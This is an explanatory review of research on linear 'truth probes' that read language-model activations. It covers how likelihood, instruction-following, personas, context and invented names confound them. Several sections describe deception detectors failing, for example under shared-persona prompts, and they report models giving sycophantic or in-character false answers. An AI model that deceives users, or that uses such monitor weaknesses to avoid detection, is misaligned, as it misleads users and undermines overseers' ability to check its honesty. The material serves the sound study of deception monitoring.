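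The ordinary held-out set contains too few discordant statements for this test. With 3% disagreement, the city probe's 300 test statements include about nine discordant ones, and chance alone could make that anything from 4 to 15. If the probe matches truth on seven of the nine (78%), the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 94%, so the result is compatible with random guessing. Finding 200 discordant statements in the same source would require about 6,700 statements.

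Discordant statements that turn up by chance may also be unusual in other ways. A true statement to which the model assigns a low probability may concern a city that the model has learned little about, and the probe may misclassify it for that reason. Researchers who write their own statements can avoid this problem by using familiar facts.

A probe can pass the test and still be influenced by the proxy. In the earlier max-margin example, the probe classified both discordant statements correctly but would misclassify statements where truth and the proxy conflicted more sharply.

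### Likely text

Likelihood is easy to measure, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. Marks and Tegmark calculated the correlation between whether their statements are true and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to those statements.

| Statements | Correlation with truth | Approximate disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cities ("is in") | 0.85 | 7.5% |
| Spanish translations ("means") | 0.95 | 2.5% |
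| Negated cities ("is not in") | −0.63 | 81.5% |
| Negated translations ("does not mean") | −0.89 | 94.5% |

The last column treats likelihood as a yes-or-no label that is "yes" for half the statements. A correlation of $r$ then means the two labels disagree on a fraction $(1-r)/2$ of the statements. Log probability is continuous, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

The negative correlations arise because the model assigns a high probability to the usual country even after "not". Given "The city of Paris is not in", it rates France as the most probable country, although that completion makes the statement false. A probe for likelihood would therefore be very accurate on the Spanish translations, but on their negations it would tend to label true statements false and false statements true.

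Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe to see how it behaves. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. In one passage, a programmer's remark about having installed Python is followed by the unlikely word "together". The passages were not factual statements, so a probe could learn to separate likely from unlikely endings without learning anything about truth.

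Probes trained on these passages were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some other collections, especially those where likely statements tend to be false. By contrast, when probes were trained on true and false statements, adding negated city statements to the training data improved their accuracy on negated translations, where a likelihood probe should fail. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text.

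That is good evidence that likelihood is not the whole explanation, at least for probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. However, the "likely" labels depend on a single token at the end of an arbitrary passage, and a model could represent the plausibility of a whole claim differently. Every statement in the negated collections also contains "not", so those collections change polarity as well as likelihood.

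Marks and Tegmark deliberately left instructions out of their study. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model says that Paris is in Egypt, the reply is false but follows the instruction. Their statements don't respond to any request, so they can't be used to test whether a probe tracks truth or compliance.

### Personas, beliefs and brackets

Von Klinski and colleagues (September 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception in settings where truth conflicts with the model's instructions. They also tested a version of the plain truth probe adapted to chat.

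They first had to decide what counts as true when a model plays a character. Their standard is the default belief, meaning the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question in that role and kept only questions on which the assistant's answers matched the facts. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if the character would sincerely believe it, because the user gets the same wrong information whatever led the model to produce it.

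The experiment has 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are types of people who exist today (such as flat-earthers), five come from fictional worlds, and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, assigns the character, for example "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." The prompts could describe a character but not include instructions on how to answer the questions.

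Three models each answered 1,486 questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, once as the character and once as the helpful assistant. This gave a dataset of 8,916 answers. A language model screened each pair of answers for clear disagreement, and one of the researchers then checked them by hand.

Most of the earlier probes separated these answers reasonably well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. It could also have used likelihood, because the true answer was more likely in 83.1% of pairs.

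Von Klinski and colleagues' shared-persona control removes the clue in the prompt by placing both answers after the character's prompt, as though the model had given each in that role. This also makes two proxies disagree with truth, because the false answer now complies with the instruction to play the character and is usually the likelier one.

They then built three smaller datasets, each designed to set truth against one named proxy:

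- For likelihood, the prompt contains a quiz in which false answers earn points. The model sees 16 rounds, mostly answered falsely, and then a new question, such as whether 11 is a prime number. The false answer was the likelier one in all 100 pairs.
- For persona belief, the model plays someone with a private false belief, for example that 7 times 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with this belief. This dataset also has 100 pairs.
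- For compliance, the prompt demands a format, such as a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 then appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Other prompts demand round brackets, so neither shape gives the answer away. There are 200 correct and 200 incorrect answers.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A high score always means the probe ranked true answers above false ones. In the "own prompts" column, each answer follows the prompt that produced it.

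| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, affirmative and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
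| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
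| New probe, with forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The plain truth probe scored 0.982 on the likelihood test, so likelihood poorly explains what it reads. It scored 0.070 on the compliance test, an almost complete reversal. The likelihood test alone would not have revealed this.

Step 2 of the procedure would not have given a warning either. The plain statements came with no instructions, so there was no agreement between truth and compliance to measure. Von Klinski and colleagues hypothesize that the link comes from the model itself. Its later training taught it to be honest, so a dishonest answer breaks a rule, and the model may represent dishonesty and rule-breaking in similar ways. If they are right, a proxy can affect a probe even if it never varied in the probe's training data.

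Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on compliance except the one trained on "Are you being deceptive?", which ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests. But failing on compliance did not reliably predict failing under the shared persona. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, yet it scored 0.901 under the shared persona, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. Putting a number in the required brackets and staying in character both count as compliance in ordinary English, but they may be different properties inside the model.

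The results also vary between models. With the same kind of training data, that probe scored 0.989 on compliance in Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 in Gemma 4 31B, so a probe's compliance score on one model may not carry over to another.

One objection to the shared-persona control is that it supplies a true answer the model would not normally give in that role, so a probe might fail simply because the text is out of place. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the one out of place. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 under the shared persona, and all ten probes averaged 0.798 instead of 0.676. Out-of-place text alone therefore does not explain the failures. The assistant's prompt is still a poor test of truth, because the true answer is again both the more likely one and the one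 that complies with the instructions.

### Training on forced opposites

The new probe in the last row of the table uses the same statements about cities and translations as the chat version, and adds statements about the symbols of chemical elements. More importantly, it adds a third kind of example, in which the system prompt says "No matter the question, always answer with No" and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. Other prompts force a "Yes" where the truth is "No". The models put more than 99% of the probability for the two answers on the false one, so the true answer both breaks the instruction and is unlikely.

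The earlier example with $u$ for truth and $v$ for likelihood shows why this helps, if $v$ now stands for compliance. In the other two kinds of example, the user asks the model to state a fact, so true statements comply and false ones do not. Those make up two thirds of the training data, and forced-opposite questions make up the rest. The average activation of the true answers is then

$$\left(u,\ \frac{2v - v}{3}\right) = \left(u,\ \frac{v}{3}\right)$$

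A difference-of-means probe gives compliance a third of the weight it would otherwise have. A true answer that breaks an instruction scores in proportion to $u^2 - v^2/3$, so the probe still gets it wrong if $v^2$ is more than three times $u^2$. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can reduce the weight on compliance further, because only the first number separates true from false in all the examples, and any weight on the second brings the forced-opposite answers closer to the boundary.

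The new probe's perfect scores on the three proxy datasets are partly a result of how it was trained. Its training examples included conflicts between truth and likelihood and between truth and compliance, and two of the datasets test those same conflicts. Von Klinski and colleagues say the result is not very surprising. The scores do show that the probe generalized from yes-or-no questions about chemical symbols to numbers in brackets. The third dataset tests conflicts between truth and a character's private belief, which were not in the training data, and the score there also rose, from 0.791 for the chat version to 1.000.

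The persona results are better evidence, because the questions and characters were new to the probe. Under the shared persona, the AUROC rose from 0.885 with the chat version to 0.976 with the new probe. On Gemma 4, it rose from 0.215 to 0.988. A version without the element statements did just as well on Llama, so the third topic was not responsible for the improvement. The new probe was the only one to score at least 0.900 on both persona tests in all three models.

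On each model, the probe did worst on a fictional character. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these fictional worlds so fully that the model entangles facts about them with facts about the real world.

On Gemma 4, the earlier "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Someone running only the three proxy tests would have missed this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounding factors probably remain to be found.

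One possible explanation is the question that the probe relies on. The probe reads the model's activation as the model answers "Did you lie?", and a model playing a character may answer for the character. A conspiracy theorist who believes the Moon landing was faked is lying when he says it was real. If that is what happened, the probe was fairly good at detecting statements that contradicted the character's beliefs but bad at detecting those that contradicted the model's default belief. The persona-belief test would not have revealed this, because it only describes a private belief and explicitly allows the reply to contradict it.

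### The surrounding text

Contexts other than persona prompts can also move a probe's score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of ordinary sentences placed before a statement. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the context says that New York is in the northern hemisphere. That context should raise the probe's score for "December", the correct answer. An irrelevant sentence should leave the score unchanged.

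They compared the two effects by taking a ratio,

$$E = \frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q) - p(h)|}$$

where $p(h)$ is the probability that the probe gives the statement alone, $p(h; q)$ is the probability after a relevant sentence, and $p(h; q')$ is the probability after an irrelevant one. Ideally $E$ would be 0. A value of 1 means that the irrelevant sentence moved the score as far as the relevant one did.

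Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b using statements without context. When relevant context came first, the probe was 93% accurate on this kind of science question, and its average probability for correct answers rose from 0.50 to 0.78. But its error score was 0.90 when the context was irrelevant sentences and 1.04 when it was strings of random characters. Including relevant context in the training data reduced these errors to 0.58 and 0.52 and raised accuracy to 96%.

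The ratio counts movement in either direction, so an error near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that irrelevant text systematically makes statements look truer. The movements may mostly cancel out over many statements, which would explain how accuracy stays high. But this doesn't help someone who uses a probe to judge a single statement.

*How Context Shapes Truth* compares the direction from false to true in four models, with and without relevant context. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, where probes do poorly anyway. They were closest in the middle layers but never coincided. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than context that agreed with it. A probe fitted to statements without context is therefore likely to be least reliable when someone has just told the model something false, which is one of the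 cases where a truth probe would be most useful.

Adding discordant examples to a probe's training data also partly helps with context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong yes-or-no answers. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and it should reverse its answers. On held-out science questions, this instruction shrank the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. After a few reversed examples, the wrong answers scored higher. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day versions of the questions to its training data, which is similar to the forced-opposite remedy.

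The new probe was meant to be consistent whether or not it was opposite day. It was tested on two existing conversations, replayed to the model as though it had taken part. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe ranked the answers to general science questions correctly throughout, but its ranking reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation.

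The consciousness conversation is hard to interpret as evidence, because nobody can say with confidence what the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. They also chose the layer with these conversations in mind, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the results. A science-fiction story that was clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. In both conversations, the probe would have passed a test on general facts, so a test of context needs discordant statements about the context's own subject.

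### Does role-play change what the model represents as true?

These failures might suggest that a model playing a character comes to represent that character's beliefs as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests this with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. For each persona, it compares false statements that would have seemed true at the time, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with ones that would have seemed false even then. All of these statements are false, so truth can't explain a difference in scores between the two groups. The comparison is designed so that the groups differ in whether the persona would accept the statements.

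When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to play one of these people, the scores of false claims that the person would have believed fell less than those of other falsehoods. This held for all 15 personas. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character had a similar effect. But the believed falsehoods stayed on the false side. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning raised them by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that are true now and that the person would also have accepted scored 0.86.

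Other kinds of training moved the scores further. Narrow training that made the model broadly misaligned raised its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale. It also rotated the truth direction, which then had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. Anyone who relies on a probe should repeat the discordant tests after further training.

The small shift under role-play seems to conflict with the persona failures that von Klinski and colleagues found. They point out that the historical statements appear in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would make those claims itself. That may matter, although scoring the statements as the model's own words did not significantly change the historical results. The experiments also differ in that one measures how far a persona moves falsehoods towards the true side, while the other measures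 how often a true answer outranks a false one when likelihood and compliance favour the false one. A probe can therefore show little shift in the first experiment and still fail the second.

Chat format alone can make a truth probe fail. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained its probe on plain text and then applied it to ordinary true and false statements in chat format, with no persona. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. The plain truth probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested on the same model read layer 18, so its AUROC of 0.607 under the shared persona may be due more to the chat format than to the persona. When they kept the plain training statements but read the marker at the end of the text instead of the statement's last token, the AUROC rose to 0.898. For compliance, the same change raised the score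 only from 0.070 to 0.164.

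## Tests on new subjects and on statements with no truth value

Testing the probe on a new subject can expose proxies that nobody has thought of, whereas a discordant test works only against a proxy that someone has already identified. The researcher scores the city probe, without retraining it, on statements about another subject, such as medicines. If the probe relied on a quirk of the city statements that the new statements lack, its score should fall towards chance.

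Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call this the generalization criterion and link it to Herrmann and Levinstein's Uniformity requirement. A belief-like representation meets this requirement if the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. Uniformity also matters in practice, because a probe trained on one subject is useful on another only if the same direction separates true statements from false ones in both.

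A transfer score means little alone. The researcher also needs the score of a second probe, trained on the new subject itself.

| City probe, tested on medicines | Medicine probe, tested on medicines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The city probe reads something that goes with truth in both subjects |
| Near chance | High | The labels are decodable for medicines, but the city probe misses them |
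| Near chance | Near chance | Nothing about the city probe, since the model may not know the facts |

Even the best result, in the first row, does not rule out some proxies, because a new subject can expose a proxy only if the proxy agrees with truth less often there than on the original subject. For example, a probe that tracked only likelihood would score about 92.5% on Marks and Tegmark's city statements and about 97.5% on their Spanish translations.

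### From one dataset to forty

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA using activations from the chat version of LLaMA2-7b. The probe scored 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but transferred poorly, averaging 54% on eight other datasets. When they fine-tuned the entire model on the same data, it did little better, scoring 80% on TruthfulQA and 57% on the other datasets, so the narrow training data were at least partly responsible for the poor transfer.

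Liu and colleagues then trained probes on more than 40 datasets and reached about 70% accuracy on kinds of task absent from training. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance. They took this as support for a single boundary between true and false that works across tasks. But they had GPT-4-turbo write the wrong answers for many datasets, so a probe could have learned to recognise some feature of its writing in one dataset and used it in others.

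### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth as well as the subject.

| Kind | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", in reply to a description of a wrong act |

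They fitted logistic regression probes to activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's reply. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds had AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out items of that kind and also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

This rules out many proxies tied to one subject, but it doesn't favour truth over general acceptance, because a probe for what is generally accepted would handle all five kinds. The fictional statements may even favour general acceptance. Peter Pan does not exist, so it is debatable whether "Peter Pan can fly" is true, but people certainly say it about him.

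The same probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first contains what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lies. They built it in three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a biography of an expert user who is confident of a different answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to the user's answer.
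3. Pair each of these with a case that has the same question and biography, except that the user favours the model's original answer and the model sticks to it.

The model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, but only in one does it contradict what it said before.

These answers may not be lies. If a physics professor tells a model that the answer is D, the model might come to represent D as correct, and a truth probe should then score D as true. The model switched answers on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it had been unsure or wrong, which fits persuasion as well as flattery. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model had been confident, or only those where it had been right, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Training after the initial next-word stage may also matter. With slightly different settings,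 probes for the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. With these labels, a probe that detects literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that detects whether a statement fits the prompt would have an AUROC of 1. The actual AUROC was about 0.55, which is close to neither. They also trained a probe on this dataset, and it scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. It should have done well there if it had learned to detect whether a statement fits the prompt, because most of the ordinary statements follow the request "Please tell me a fact."

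### Does a probe that works everywhere read one thing?

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, and that probes trained on one kind of truth fail to find them. Their spectrum hypothesis is that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between.

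The joint probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because its test items came from the same mixture of datasets as its training items. Suppose a model had two unrelated signals, one for whether a city statement is true and one for whether a sum is correct. City statements have activations (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, and sums have (0, 1) if correct and (0, −1) if incorrect. A probe with the direction (1, 1) would classify every statement correctly, even though the model has no common signal for truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones. A better test would be to leave out each dataset in turn, train the probe on the others, and score it on the one left out.

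Another difficulty with the labels is that the joint probe has to rank false statements above true ones to do well under the dishonest-person prompt. This should count as a failure if the goal is to detect literal truth, though it may be acceptable if the goal is to detect honesty relative to what the user expects.

The evidence for narrow directions is firmer. Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe to all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another. After removing the general directions, and then those that several datasets shared, they fitted probes to single datasets. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the rest. Such a direction would score well in a held-out test on its own subject, and the test wouldn't show that it fails on others. An ordinary probe may well mix narrow and general directions.

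They also found that they could predict transfer almost perfectly by comparing two probes' directions, provided they weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary. For directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, their measure is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of only 0.20. The weighted version is 0.89, because the second number hardly varies and so has little effect on the scores.

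Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. This close fit is less surprising given that the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Its numerator is the covariance of the scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If the probe trained on the target subject matches the labels almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate with its scores will match them too.

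The measure also cannot predict transfer to a subject without labels, because it requires a probe trained on that subject. It does show that ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading, since two probes can have nearly perpendicular directions and still rank the same statements in much the same order.

### The same facts in harder statements

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder to check. All their factual statements are about which country a city is in. The simplest statements are about one city. Others are about how many cities on a list are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The longer lists have five or six cities.

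At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. The five-city labels were therefore decodable, but the two-city probe missed most of the signal, as in the second row of the table at the start of this section. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check a two-city list by looking up each city separately, without counting. Performance began to drop at three cities, even for probes trained on lists of that length.

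Probes show a similar limit on arithmetic. One trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. Yet probes trained on single operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple city statements, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". Few proxies could explain this transfer, because "37 + 15 = 52" isn't a popular fact, and the false equations were wrong by at most 10, so they don't look absurd. Likelihood could still explain it, because a model that can add will assign a high probability to "52" after "37 + 15 =".

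The failures on harder statements are difficult to attribute to the probe alone. Longer lists make longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate length from difficulty. They also didn't check whether the model could classify the statements correctly. If the model hasn't computed the count by the full stop, no probe can read the statement's truth value from its activation there.

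Instructions in the prompt also affect how well probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones at many layers. The weighted similarity shows that this angle alone may matter little, but the old probes also lost accuracy on the new activations, sharply at some layers. Instructions sometimes improved transfer. Without the question, probes trained on two-operation equations transferred poorly to simple city statements. With several wordings of the question, they averaged 0.96 on those statements, though they still failed on the longer lists.

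### Balancing the labels on a model's own answers

When a model writes its own answers, correct answers may differ from incorrect ones in length or style, and those differences may vary between datasets. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these clues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word, rather than the answer itself, was right.

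| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | agrees |
| Correct | False | disagrees |
| Wrong | True | disagrees |
| Wrong | False | agrees |

With equal numbers in all four rows, neither the answer alone nor the added word alone predicts the label. Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on two other sets, HaluEval and PopQA. For comparison, they also trained networks in the usual way, to predict from the end of the answer whether it was correct. Each cell below gives the AUROC for the four-row method first, then for the usual method.

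| Model | TriviaQA, held out | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The four-row method won five of the six transfer tests. On Gemma and Llama it did so despite a lower held-out score, so anyone choosing by held-out score would have picked the method that transferred worse. The scores are modest, though. The two methods also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

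The balancing also doesn't stop a probe from using a proxy such as answer length. Suppose short answers are correct 70% of the time and long ones 30%. A probe could predict "agrees" for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and "disagrees" otherwise, and be right 70% of the time using only length and the added word. A neural network can learn this combination, and Bhandari and colleagues say they have not yet checked whether theirs did.

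A linear probe can't combine the two clues by itself, for the same reason it couldn't compare two continents in the earlier example. The best of their linear methods on TriviaQA still transferred above chance in all six tests, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.70. That suggests the models themselves compare the added word with something that correlates with correctness.

### Cities that do not exist

So far, every test statement has been true or false. Selectivity is a probe's ability to withhold a verdict when a statement is neither true nor false for the model. The city probe cannot do this, because its score always falls on one side of the boundary.

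Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested selectivity with statements about places that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They counted how often short runs of letters follow one another in real names and generated new names with the same patterns. They started with 500 invented cities, removed any that matched an entry in a geographical database, and searched the web for the rest, which left 219.

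They did the same for medicines, diseases and ordinary nouns, and built three datasets:

| Dataset | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 |
| Medicines and what they treat | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 |

About half the statements in each dataset contain "not". The researchers ran the datasets through 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

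The label "neither" describes the model's knowledge rather than the world. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define it as a lack of sufficient support for either a statement or its negation, which is the position of a model that has never encountered the name Staakess. A reader who knows that Staakess doesn't exist could still reasonably call the statement false.

### Letting a two-class probe abstain

Faulting a probe for never labelling a statement "neither" would be unfair if it had no such option, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added conformal prediction, a method that turns a score into a set of plausible labels. This method needs a calibration set, a separate group of labelled statements not used in training.

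Each calibration statement has a margin, meaning its score if it is true and minus its score if it is false. A large positive margin means the probe was clearly right, and a negative one means it was wrong. For a new statement with score $s$, the margin would be $s$ if the statement were true and $-s$ if it were false. The method keeps a label if the corresponding margin isn't unusually low:

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of calibration margins no higher than this one}}{1 + \text{number of calibration statements}} > 0.1$$

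If exactly one label remains, the probe outputs that label. If both labels or neither remain, the probe abstains, and the researchers record its output as "neither".

If there are 99 calibration statements and the tenth-lowest margin is 2, the probe keeps a label only when its margin is at least 2. A new statement that scores 5 has margins of 5 for "true" and −5 for "false", so the probe keeps only "true" and gives that as its verdict. A statement that scores 1 has margins of 1 and −1, so the probe rejects both labels and abstains.

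The method guarantees that the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new statements come from the same source as the calibration statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated the two-class probes on true and false statements only. Statements about invented cities come from a different source, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

This version is also limited because the probe abstains only on scores near the boundary, between −2 and 2 in the example. A statement that scored 50 would count as confidently true, even if no real statement had ever scored above 10. The method can therefore detect a statement about an invented city only if its score happens to fall near the boundary.

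Truth probes often give confident verdicts on statements that are neither true nor false. On the city statements, a difference-of-means probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B separated true from false well, but it also confidently labeled most of the statements about invented places true or false. Two other kinds of two-class probe often made the same mistake, including one based on the method that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation. The Llama probe was also confident about words such as "the" and "of" early in a sentence, before there was any claim to judge. This test is harsher because the probe had trained only on final tokens.

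The scoring puts two-class probes at some disadvantage. Even a probe that separated true from false perfectly would abstain on about 10% of real statements under this rule, and each abstention would count as a mistake. This lowers the probes' overall scores but can't explain their confident outputs on statements about invented cities.

### A probe with three classes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose training on true, false and "neither" statements instead. Their method fits a linear probe for each class to separate it from the other two, then converts the three scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

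The method also uses every token instead of only the last. For the "true" probe, it works as follows:

1. Fit a first classifier that assumes each true statement has at least one token that signals truth and that no other statement has any.
2. Score every token in the true statements. Mark the highest-scoring ones as positive, but only where they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as the name of the country.
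3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to the individual tokens with these new labels.

The table gives the Matthews coefficient averaged over the 16 models, without conformal prediction. As in the paper's other comparisons, the transfer scores come from whichever layer did best.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
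| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The city probe scores best on its own subject but transfers worst to others. The word probe, trained on a much wider range of topics, does better on cities than on words. Anyone using held-out scores to choose training data would choose the cities, which is the wrong choice if the probe is meant for other subjects.

When conformal prediction is used and abstentions are excluded from the scores, the average transfer score rises from 0.63 to 0.82 for the city probe, from 0.76 to 0.88 for the medicine probe, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the word probe. This means that many of the transfer errors are on statements that conformal prediction marks as uncertain.

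The three-class probe is clearly more useful than a two-class probe when a model may meet names it doesn't know, but it is less clear that the third class detects a lack of knowledge. The probe was trained on invented names and tested on others from the same generator, so its success is another held-out result that a proxy could explain, most obviously an unfamiliar string of letters. Transfer between datasets doesn't rule out that proxy, because all three datasets use names made in the same way.

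No model's training data could show whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but every word in the claim is familiar. If the probe put such claims in its third class, that would be much better evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural cases, and suggest using facts that emerged after a model was trained.

### A proxy, or a probe outside its range?

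The two-class probe on Llama-3-8B confidently labels statements about invented places as true or false, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude from this that it relies on spurious proxies. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say only that poor selectivity indicates a probe might rely on such proxies. The weaker claim is better, because a probe that mostly tracks truth can also mislabel these statements.

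Suppose the first number in an activation depends on truth and the second on how familiar the names are. True statements average (1, 1.2) and false ones (−1, 0.8), because the names in the true ones happen to be slightly more familiar. A difference-of-means probe has the direction (2, 0.4) and an offset of −0.4, so the two averages score 2.08 and −2.08. Familiarity accounts for only about 4% of the gap between them. But a statement about an invented city, with activation (0, −5), scores −2 − 0.4 = −2.4. The probe therefore rates it as more clearly false than the average false statement, even though its first number is halfway between the true and false averages.

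This probe works well on real statements. It fails on the invented city because it gives familiarity a small weight, and the names are so unfamiliar that even a small weight produces a large score. Training didn't correct this because the training data contained no names that unfamiliar.

The confident verdict shows that the score depends on something besides truth, provided the model treats the statement as neither true nor false. It doesn't show how much that other property matters on ordinary statements. To find out, a researcher could run the probe on statements about real cities, ranging from famous to obscure, and analyze the true and false statements separately. If the scores rise or fall as the cities become more obscure, familiarity affects the probe on ordinary statements too.

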